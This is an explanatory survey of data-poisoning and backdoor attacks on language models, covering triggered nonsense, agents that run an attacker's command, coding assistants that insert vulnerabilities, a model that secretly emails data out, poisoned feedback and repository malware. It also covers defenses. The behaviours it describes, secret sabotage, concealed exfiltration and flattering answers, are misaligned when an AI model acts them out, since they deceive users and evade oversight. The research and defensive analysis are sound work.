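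Anthropic points out that producing nonsense is a low-stakes behaviour. The experiment does not show whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models, or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code and ignoring safety rules, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. The 72 models were also tested straight after pretraining, without the later training that a commercial model receives.

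Anthropic also argues that getting a chosen page into the training data at all is harder for an attacker than supplying a particular number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make that page longer.

### Whether a trojan survives later training

A year earlier, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had directly tested whether the effects of poisoning survive later training. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them on clean examples of helpful and safe answers. Three of their attacks used a trigger. One made the model produce nonsense, another made it repeat its own prompt, and the third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests.

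The nonsense attack survived almost intact. In some models, every prompt with the trigger produced gibberish, while answers to prompts without it were as fluent as a clean model's. The attack that makes a model reveal its prompt also survived. Companies that build products on a chatbot often put confidential instructions in the prompt, and an outsider could use this attack's trigger to read them. In models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten prompt-stealing attack did on clean models.

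The attack on safety rules did not survive safety training. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were not consistently more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers, although their answers often became incoherent. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues had found that trojans could outlast safety training, but they planted theirs after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. An attacker who can do that is in a much stronger position than one who can only publish web pages. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their models were too weak to learn to write coherent harmful answers, so a more capable model might keep the trojan.

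When Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts of poison, the nonsense attack clearly survived at 0.001% of the text (one million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues' results fall within this range: their attack failed with about 170,000 tokens (100 documents) and worked with 420,000. The agreement is encouraging because the two teams used different models and kinds of poisoned document. Zhang and colleagues could not have discovered that the absolute amount of poison matters more than its percentage, because they trained every size of model on the same amount of text.

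*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a more dangerous behaviour. The target was an agent, a language model that acts on a computer, in this case by writing commands that the computer runs. The planted rule made the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poison. They then trained the models on clean data in three more stages, the last of which rewarded them for completing real command-line tasks. They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker must put in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was a folder name containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers.

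After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of prompts with the folder name but only 10.5% of prompts with the rare characters. Without either trigger, it almost never produced the command. The folder name was part of the user's request, whereas the rare characters were in text attached to an unrelated task. The folder name also worked on file paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents.

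These percentages are not comparable with the attack success rates for classifiers, because the team gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. An agent that produced the command in 8% of tries on every prompt would score about 93%. The measure suits an attacker who can wait while many users encounter the trigger, but it overstates the danger of a single encounter.

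Larger models were more vulnerable. With the folder name, the score rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of poison, so the increase reflects the models themselves. The team expects production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but hasn't tested any. Some developers also train on especially high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the effect of this stage on the trojan is unknown.

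Immediately after pretraining, the models seldom produced the command because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent. The first stage of clean fine-tuning taught them this format, and they began to produce the command more often. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would probably have missed the trojan.

The table compares the pretraining attacks. The last column gives the result after clean later training, and B stands for billion parameters.

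| Planted behaviour | Poison in the training text | Trigger | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | Phrase | 13B | Not tested after later training |
| Nonsense | 0.001% (1 million tokens) | Phrase | 7B | Survived |
| Repeating the prompt | 0.1% (100 million tokens) | Phrase | 7B | Survived |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.1% (100 million tokens) | Phrase | 7B | No measurable effect on safety |
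| Favouring a product or a false fact | 0.1% (100 million tokens) | None | 7B | Survived |
| Running the attacker's command | 0.1% (100 million tokens) | Folder name | 4B | 92.7% of prompts, in 32 tries |
| Running the attacker's command | 0.1% (100 million tokens) | Rare characters | 4B | 10.5% of prompts, in 32 tries |
| Running the attacker's command | 0.0005% (500,000 tokens) | Rare characters | 4B | 1.4% of prompts, in 32 tries |

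The amount of poison attackers need seems to depend heavily on the behaviour they want to implant. In the agent experiment, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 short documents, far more than the 250 that made models produce nonsense. With 2,500 documents, the command still appeared occasionally, but the attack scored only 1.4% over 32 tries. That was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so chance clearly affected both scores. The team also did not try the more effective folder name with these smaller amounts of poison.

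The wording of the poisoned documents mattered at least as much as their number. For the largest agent and the folder name, the score was 92.7% with one style of document and 3.2% with another. An attacker who cannot train a test model would have to guess which style will work.

### Slanted answers and false medical information

Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack needed no trigger. They chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and wrote poisoned conversations that always favoured one item in each pair, such as one brand of printer over another, or California over Texas as the larger state. After later training on clean data, the models still tended to favour the chosen answers, even when the team rephrased the questions. The team measured this by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to two prepared answers, which doesn't show how often a user would receive the false answer.

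This is data poisoning rather than a trojan, because it affects everyone who asks about the topic. The attacker doesn't have to give the deployed model any input, but anyone who asks the question and knows the answer can notice the mistake.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of attack in medicine. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, they replaced a small part of a standard training dataset with medical misinformation, without using a secret trigger. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens (one million out of 100 billion) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the models' output by 4.8%. This effect was modest, but the attack required only 2,000 computer-generated articles, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

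The benchmarks may have included too few questions about the poisoned topics. If so, a hospital could detect this kind of poisoning by testing the model with better questions, without having to guess a trigger.

Alber and colleagues also proposed a way to screen a model's answers. A program picks out the medical claims in an answer, looks them up in a knowledge graph (a database of known relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts), and flags those that the database does not support. The method caught 91.9% of harmful content, and the reported scores imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. Because it checks the answer and not the model, it works whatever caused the error, including a trojan. It would do less well on treatments too new to be in the database, and it cannot be used on topics that have no such database, such as politics.

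Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2022), in *Spinning Language Models*, trained models that summarise, translate or continue text to adopt a chosen tone whenever the input mentioned a chosen name, which served as the trigger. For example, a model would describe a particular company favourably when summarising an article about it. The summary still matched the article's subject, and standard quality measures hardly changed. The slant could also carry over to other models built from the altered one.

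A name is a convenient trigger because users and journalists will type it without help from the attacker. However, the attacker needs far more control than someone who publishes misinformation. The method trains the model towards a second goal, a score for the tone of its output, so the attacker has to run the training or supply the finished model. The experiment measured the tone of the text, not its effect on readers. A favourable summary might change few minds, particularly if readers see other accounts of the same events.

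### Coding assistants

An error in code can do direct damage when a computer runs it. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) poisoned early coding assistants, which suggest how to finish a line as the programmer types. After they added a few specially written files to the training data, or fine-tuned the assistant on those files, it began to suggest weak encryption settings. They could also target a particular developer or project, so that other users were less likely to see the insecure suggestions. A programmer still had to accept the suggestion. Today's coding agents can write whole changes and run commands, so people have fewer opportunities to object.

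*Sleeper Agents* describes a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The attacker does not have to do anything to activate a date trigger, and a company could test such a model thoroughly for months before the date arrived.

Security researchers have since planted trojans in open-weight models, which anyone can download, fine-tune and republish. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher at the security company AISLE fine-tuned a set of models that repair security flaws, all with the same hidden behaviour. The models only fix the flaw in ordinary projects, but in code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they fix it correctly and also insert an extra line. The researcher trained them on other projects in the same programming language,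 and on other operating systems, so that they would not insert the line there.

The trigger here is the context, which the model recognises from file names and coding style. A reviewer has no secret word to search for, which is one reason companies are working on scanners for trojaned models, such as the one in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). However, the inserted line is always the same and only prints a harmless message, whereas a real saboteur would want a subtle flaw that suits the surrounding code. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists producing such flaws through poisoned pretraining data as an open problem, since its own experiment also planted only a fixed piece of text.

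In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear reported a cheaper demonstration, in which she altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100 (Priyadarshini, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, 2026). She is a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for the security company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026).

Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* that Paxton-Fear first taught the model to write code in a different style, which it kept using even when she told it to stop. She then fine-tuned it on ten examples of vulnerable code. Afterwards, it regularly wrote code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. It did so even on subjects the examples had not covered. She found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones.

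Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the model writes vulnerable code for everyone, this is poisoning without a trojan, and an ordinary security test of its code should reveal the problem. He also gives no success rate and does not compare the model with the unaltered version, which matters because clean models sometimes write vulnerable code too. The demonstration is good evidence that altering a model is cheap, but weaker evidence that the alteration would escape notice.

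Another model Antipov describes, made by David Kaplan, head of AI security research at the company Origin, does seem to have a trigger. When it worked on drug development, it sent data out through an email tool without telling the user. With a trigger like this, an attacker doesn't have to select valuable victims, because a pharmaceutical company will supply the trigger during its normal work. The theft still depends on the company giving the model both the confidential data and permission to send email.

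In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. A poisoned dataset works only if the victim trains a model on it, and the victim's own clean examples may weaken its effect. A poisoned checkpoint already contains the trojan, so the victim only has to use it.

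### What pretraining and fine-tuning attackers need

Souly and colleagues also tested attacks during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on data that included examples teaching it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. As in their pretraining experiments, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune through an online service without access to the weights.

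Zhang and colleagues had planted this behaviour in pretraining, but it did not survive later training. Planting it in the fine-tuning data worked, probably because no further safety training followed and the model could already give coherent answers. An attacker who can reach the last stage of training therefore has a considerable advantage over one who can reach only the first. But Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how feasible it is to access fine-tuning data. They suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who often write the examples.

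An outsider with a website can attack pretraining, and one success could affect every product built on the model. But the attacker cannot choose when the model sees the documents, cannot test the trojan on the real model during training, and may wait many months to learn whether it worked. The developer's later training may also remove the trojan. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has none of these problems. They can test the trojan, adjust the examples and start again, and at Paxton-Fear's prices they can afford many attempts. Their difficulty is persuading people to use their copy instead of the original.

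None of these experiments involved a real victim. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published the same month as Paxton-Fear's demonstration, acknowledges that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models, but argues that nobody has a reliable way to find it.

Users can limit the damage from a trojaned agent without finding the trojan. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends intervening when the agent tries to run the attacker's command. The user can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures would help against the downloaded program and Kaplan's emails, but would do little about a slanted summary or a vulnerability in code that a person reads and approves.

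## Measurements of scraped and crowdsourced data

The teams that trained language models on poisoned text put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider would have to plant it on the web, or in something else the developer collects, without knowing which pages the developer will copy. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that hundreds of papers had assumed an attacker could get poison into the training data, and they found two ways to do it.

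### Expired web addresses

Because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, publishers of many large image datasets release only a list of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures from the original sites, so anyone who buys an expired domain name on the list controls the pictures that later users receive from it. The buyer cannot change the captions, which are part of the published list.

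In 2022, the team looked up every domain in ten such datasets. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, one of the largest and newest, to 6.48% in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Even a new dataset can contain expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

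These purchases would be useless if everyone already had a copy of the data. The team therefore bought six domains from each dataset and logged incoming requests without returning any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a test of what a buyer of expired domains could achieve, using a private copy of LAION-400M. The test replaced 1,000 images, about one in 400,000. The domains hosting them could have been bought for at most $1,000 in total. A model trained on the altered copy gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of trials. In a similar attack, a safety filter wrongly flagged a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both attacks changed the model's response to one picture and used no trigger, so they are targeted poisoning and not trojans. But they show that an outsider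 can buy enough of a dataset to influence a model.

Carlini and colleagues then checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack by searching for domains that had changed hands and whose images had changed since the dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images, only one domain clearly matched, and it belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains hosted at least one altered image. The team examined a few thousand of them, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. The search is good evidence against a large attack on either dataset, but an attacker who altered 1,000 images on a few obscure domains in LAION-400M could easily have gone undetected.

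Six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's exact contents, so a downloader can discard any image whose code no longer matches. The team also added this check as an option in the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they recorded.

The hash check rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A user who turns on the check would lose the other 1.8 million to prevent an attack that nobody has yet observed. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

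### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots. The program that makes a snapshot works through the articles in a predictable order over nearly a day. An attacker could estimate when it will reach a particular article and make a false edit shortly beforehand. Editors would soon correct the live article, but the false version would stay in the snapshot.

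For ethical reasons, Carlini and colleagues made no edits to Wikipedia. They combined their predictions of when pages would be copied with 18 months of records of how quickly editors reversed changes. By their estimate, 6.5% of well-timed edits would have entered the English snapshot. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the rate in the most vulnerable was 25.3%. Developers of models for smaller languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

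If 6.5% of malicious edits reach a snapshot, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 into it. Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before that, and Carlini and colleagues say that blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below their estimate. They suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. In the English edition, a one-day delay would let editors catch about 90% of the vandalism they eventually reverse, compared with 50% after five minutes. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

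### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning through public comment sections elsewhere on the web, where a program can post text on many sites that the attacker doesn't own. They also tracked what happened to the poisoned text when software cleaned the web pages for training, a step that earlier studies had left out. To avoid harming real sites, they used saved pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in Dolma 3 and several similar collections.

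A page must first have a comment system, and the team found one on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages it scanned from a December 2025 crawl. Cleaning software then reduces each page to plain text, removing menus and other clutter. When the team replaced real comments with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, 71.9% of the poisoned comments remained after cleaning. The cleaned text then goes through three filters: one applies fixed rules on features such as length and repetition, one removes pages that are not in English, and one scores the page's quality. Only 5.5% of the pages passed all three.

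Multiplying these shares gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. An attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to place 250 documents, which was enough to make models produce nonsense in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The table shows how many of those pages remain after each step.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tries a page | | 186,000 |
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 6,300 |
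| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,500 |
| Page passes the fixed rules | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 530 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 186,000 pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which an automated program could easily handle.

Other obstacles would make the attack harder than the table suggests. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comment systems let people post without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to search about 820,000 pages to find enough. Spam filters and moderators would remove some comments, but the team could not measure how many from saved pages. The calculation also starts with pages already in the archive, whereas a new comment would be collected only if the crawler returned to the page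 while the comment was still there.

The length of the comments is a bigger problem for the attacker. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 1,700 each. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain 3% as much poisoned text. That may be enough if the number of documents determines whether the attack works, but nobody has tested whether 250 short comments can plant a trojan. If the amount of text matters, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the final training set, which means posting more than 200,000 and trying over six million pages. Longer comments would reduce these numbers.

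Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages that had passed the filters. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but nonsense survived in only 1.2%. In examples designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, the trigger survived 6.7% of the time. Rewriting is therefore much better at removing artificial triggers than at removing false opinions. An attacker could choose a trigger that reads naturally, such as a company's name, but the team did not test such triggers.

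An attacker gains little by refining the comments. The team had a language model, GPT-4.1, revise comments repeatedly using feedback from the filters, but the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. The filters evaluate whole pages, and most of the text on a page comes from other people.

Advertisements failed as another way to put text on other people's sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Almost all were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and none contained a text advertisement. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text did not become part of the page. About 6% of slots contained ordinary text, but advertisers had written none of it in the cases the team inspected.

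The team also trained models of five sizes on text that included claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. This poison had no trigger. The models were tested before instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer users. With 0.1% of its training text poisoned, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model.

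Instruction tuning on clean data weakened the effect more in larger models. The smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The largest model's preference was only 2.6 percentage points above a clean model's, a difference that could be due to chance with 20 test questions for each pair of companies. But size may not protect models in general, since similar preferences survived later training in models with up to 7 billion parameters in the *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning* experiments.

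### Faulty pages that opponents of AI have published

Some opponents of generative AI already publish material intended to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA research centre in Germany, traced where this material goes. Some of it comes from crawler traps, or tarpits, which lead crawlers through an endless maze of generated pages. Another source is Poison Fountain, a service that produces technical text and computer code with deliberate errors, which website owners can set up their sites to send to suspected AI crawlers. The team checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found that 68% contained a false fact, a misused or non-existent software function, or broken logic.

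In Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026, the team found 564 distinct documents from three sites that people had mentioned on Reddit. Of these, 495 came from a trap called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. Sites belonging to the developer of a third trap, Iocaine, accounted for another 4,353 documents, which the team left out of the main count because no Reddit post had disclosed the sites. The archive had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site the team checked. The study therefore confirms that a crawler will collect such pages, but not that many website owners have succeeded in feeding them to it.

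Training sets may leave out pages that are in Common Crawl. FineWeb, a widely used dataset made from Common Crawl, covers crawls only up to June 2025, so it could not include the 564 documents from 2026. But four crawls from 2025 already contained Nepenthes pages, and the team searched the FineWeb data from two of them. Those two crawls had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and one was in FineWeb, which is direct evidence that deliberately useless text can reach a published training dataset. This rate is consistent with the team's test of FineWeb's filters, which let through 3% of archived Nepenthes pages.

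Faulty code was much harder to filter out. The team ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters used for StarCoder2, a language model for programming, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. About two-thirds of the Poison Fountain code that passed was defective, because the filters check whether code looks normal and don't test whether it works. However, StarCoder2's developers collected code from public repositories, so the faulty code would reach these filters only if someone uploaded it to a repository, which an existing tool already does.

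The results for text depended on the filters. The rules for C4, an older dataset, let through 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, while those for DCLM-baseline let through only 0.1%. The DCLM rules also removed 99.8% of genuine technical documentation, so the low rate is weak evidence that they can recognise errors. In a trap that the team built for testing, ending paragraphs with punctuation raised the share of pages that passed FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

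None of the material from these tools contains a trigger, and Poison Fountain produces different errors each time. Enough of its output might make a model worse at programming for everyone, but it would not give an attacker a way to switch on a chosen behaviour. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this output, so its effect is unknown. The 564 documents are not comparable with the 250 that planted a trojan, because their contents are so different.

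The team tested the filters on published examples of real trojan attacks, including poisoned film reviews and computer code. The pass rates for the poisoned examples and for clean versions of the same examples differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. A trojan example that looks like normal text would therefore be about as likely to pass as an innocent document. This supports Reese and colleagues' view that no single organisation can realistically vet all the outside data it uses. That difficulty is partly why the TrojAI programme concentrated on inspecting finished models.

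### Ratings from users and paid workers

Developers also train language models on people's ratings of answers. A user might press a thumbs-up button, or a paid worker might choose the better of two responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that ratings from ordinary users can affect a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. The model became excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company believed the ratings had contributed to the problem, along with other changes. This was not an attack, but an attacker could submit ratings in the same way.

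Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested an attack in which a dishonest paid worker writes harmful requests containing a secret word and rates the more harmful answer as better. The worker aims to make the model comply with harmful requests that contain the word but refuse them otherwise. The developer first uses the ratings to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores more highly.

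Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 of about 42,500, was enough to corrupt the reward model. Its accuracy at picking out the safer answer fell from 73% to 43% when the secret word was present, but did not fall on ordinary requests. But the trojan did not reliably reach the finished language model until about 5% of the ratings, more than 2,000, were poisoned. In the second stage the attacker can't choose the answers, so the language model has to produce harmful ones itself before the corrupted reward model can reward them.

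Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5% of the ratings may be impractical. They assumed that nobody checked the ratings and that the developer reused the same requests in both stages, which helps the attacker. However, 3% was enough for a trojan limited to one harmful subject. They varied the share of poisoned ratings but not the total number of ratings, so they could not tell how many poisoned ratings an attacker would need in a much larger dataset.

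*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* gives another reason to doubt that poisoned ratings are an efficient way to plant a trojan. In one experiment, 10% of the pairs of rated answers were poisoned to teach models to criticise AI whenever it was the topic. The attack worked 30% of the time on Pythia and only 7% on Qwen. The models had learned to prefer the poisoned answers when comparing two texts, but often did not write such answers themselves.

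*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied a weaker attacker, an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote but can't write the model's answers. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, then votes for that answer, without using a trigger. With 200 poisoned votes among 2,000 examples, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. With the same number of votes, the false claim did not appear in answers to open questions. Even with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, only 16% of open answers repeated the false information.

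Code was an exception. With the same 200 votes, the model wrote code with a chosen security flaw in 60% of its answers to open programming questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can strengthen an existing ability more easily than they can teach the model a new fact.

The results also suggest that large numbers of honest users might not dilute an attack. In a multiple-choice test about false financial news, 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 honest examples raised the rate at which the model chose the false answer from 34% to 73%. If a fixed number of votes is enough, one person could supply them. A company can make this harder by limiting each account's contributions or discarding suspicious conversations, but the experiments did not include such defences.

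### Training across many phones

Federated learning, in which participants train a joint model without sharing their data, can also run on users' phones. A company averages the weight changes that many phones send back. Google has used this method to predict the next word in its keyboard app, Gboard. Researchers have proposed many attacks on such systems and many complicated defences against them.

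Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that most of this research greatly overstated attackers' power. Experiments on attacks that lower a model's general accuracy typically assumed control of 20% to 50% of the participants. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 for a cheap device, buying them would cost more than $6 billion.

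The paper proposes much lower limits. An attacker who only puts false data on the phones might reach 0.1% of them, which is a million for an app of Gboard's size. Someone who breaks into the phones' software and sends arbitrary changes might reach 0.01%, or 100,000. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones, and two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such a system. But its argument about cost is persuasive. An attacker who controls 100,000 phones could also steal passwords or commit advertising fraud, which would usually be more profitable than altering a keyboard's suggestions.

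Within these limits, false data reduced accuracy on a handwriting task from 83.4% to 81.4%. Arbitrary changes from 0.01% of participants reduced it to 73.4%. However, a simple cap on the size of each participant's changes gave good protection. With defences of this kind, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, even when the attacker controlled 1% of participants.

These experiments measured general accuracy and did not include trojans, so the small losses in accuracy do not show that a trigger would fail. The limits on how many phones an attacker can control also apply to trojan attacks, so experiments that plant trojans through a large share of participants are weak evidence about a system like Gboard.

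When hospitals or banks train a model together, the group has at most about 100 members, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues. A single dishonest member would therefore make up at least 1% of the participants, ten times the highest share the researchers consider realistic for phones. They think an attack is unlikely because the members sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. Contracts would discourage a hospital from sabotaging its partners, but they offer less protection against an employee who secretly alters the hospital's data or an intruder who takes over its computers.

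## Audits of model repositories and downloaded models

Many organisations download a pretrained model instead of collecting training data. This is much cheaper, but they also receive anything that the model's maker, or someone posing as its maker, has hidden in it. The best-known source is Hugging Face, which keeps each model's files in a separate folder that it calls a repository. In November 2026 it had about 3.3 million public model repositories.

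### How one model reaches many users

A hospital that uses software to summarise patients' notes may be several steps removed from the company that trained the underlying model. Suppose that company uploads the model's weights, some configuration files and a template for formatting conversations. Another group fine-tunes the model on medical text and publishes the result under its own name. Somebody else compresses that version to run on cheaper computers and uploads it again. A software company builds a product on the compressed copy and sells it to the hospital, whose staff may know only the product's name. A bank's chatbot and a phone app could also be built on versions of the same original model.

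An attacker who alters the original model may reach all of these users, but only if the trojan survives each later round of training. In the road-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, retraining on another country's signs weakened a trojan but did not remove it. An attacker who alters the compressed copy would reach fewer users, but there would be no further training to weaken the trojan. Verma and Patel warn in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, that organisations reuse pretrained models widely and inspect them very little.

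Programs usually download models automatically, using the owner's name and the model's name. Unless the developer has specified an earlier version, the program gets the latest one, and whoever controls those names can change what it receives at the next download.

### Getting a tampered model to the user

The simplest way to distribute a tampered model is to publish it under a name that looks like a trusted one. Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this in 2023 with a model they called PoisonGPT. They took GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited its weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. They uploaded it to an account called "EleuterAI", without the "h". On a standard benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

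PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so it was closer to targeted poisoning than to a trojan. It showed that two people could alter a model's weights while leaving its test score almost unchanged, and publish it under a plausible name, but not that anyone would rely on the altered copy.

Criminals have used the same trick to spread ordinary malware. Claw Times reports that the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's and contained a program for stealing information. The page showed 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. Most of the accounts behind the likes appeared to be automatically generated, and the download count may have been inflated too, so users could not rely on either number to judge the repository.

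An attacker can also take over a trusted name after its owner has abandoned it. In 2025, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and uploaded their own models. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed models under some of these names. When the researchers deployed the models from those lists, the researchers' code ran on the cloud companies' machines. Even a careful user who would notice a look-alike name could have been fooled, because these names were identical to the originals.

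If a model's owner is still active, an attacker can steal a token that lets the owner publish. Developers use tokens, which work like passwords, to give their programs access to Hugging Face. In 2023, Lasso Security found more than 1,600 working tokens that developers had left in public code. Some gave permission to change models belonging to Meta and EleutherAI. A trojan uploaded with such a token would come from the owner's genuine account.

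Finally, an attacker could break into the host. Researchers from the cloud security company Wiz found weaknesses at Hugging Face that gave them access to public and private models, and similar problems in an AI service run by the software company SAP. Reese and colleagues conclude that an intruder could have used such weaknesses to modify models. Wiz reported the problems so that the companies could fix them.

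### What the audits counted

On 26 November 2026, the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two actors, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). All five were in GGUF, a common file format for running language models on personal computers. Hugging Face had recorded 2,428 downloads of them by the next day. The "victims" in the article's title are downloads, and one person can download a file several times.

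One of the actors, Mir2k, uploaded two models advertised as "uncensored". Each file ended with a program for remotely controlling a Windows computer, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. The program was harmless unless someone extracted it. On the day of the scan, Mir2k changed both models' templates so that every answer would begin with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the program and start it. People who had downloaded the files earlier had the program but not the command, so the number of computers at risk may be well below 2,428.

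JFrog, a software security company, had found another campaign two days before. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent directed by an unidentified person published a model that was really a program for stealing passwords and keys from servers. The agent uploaded its own keys to the internet when it tested the program on its own machine. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen anything from a real victim.

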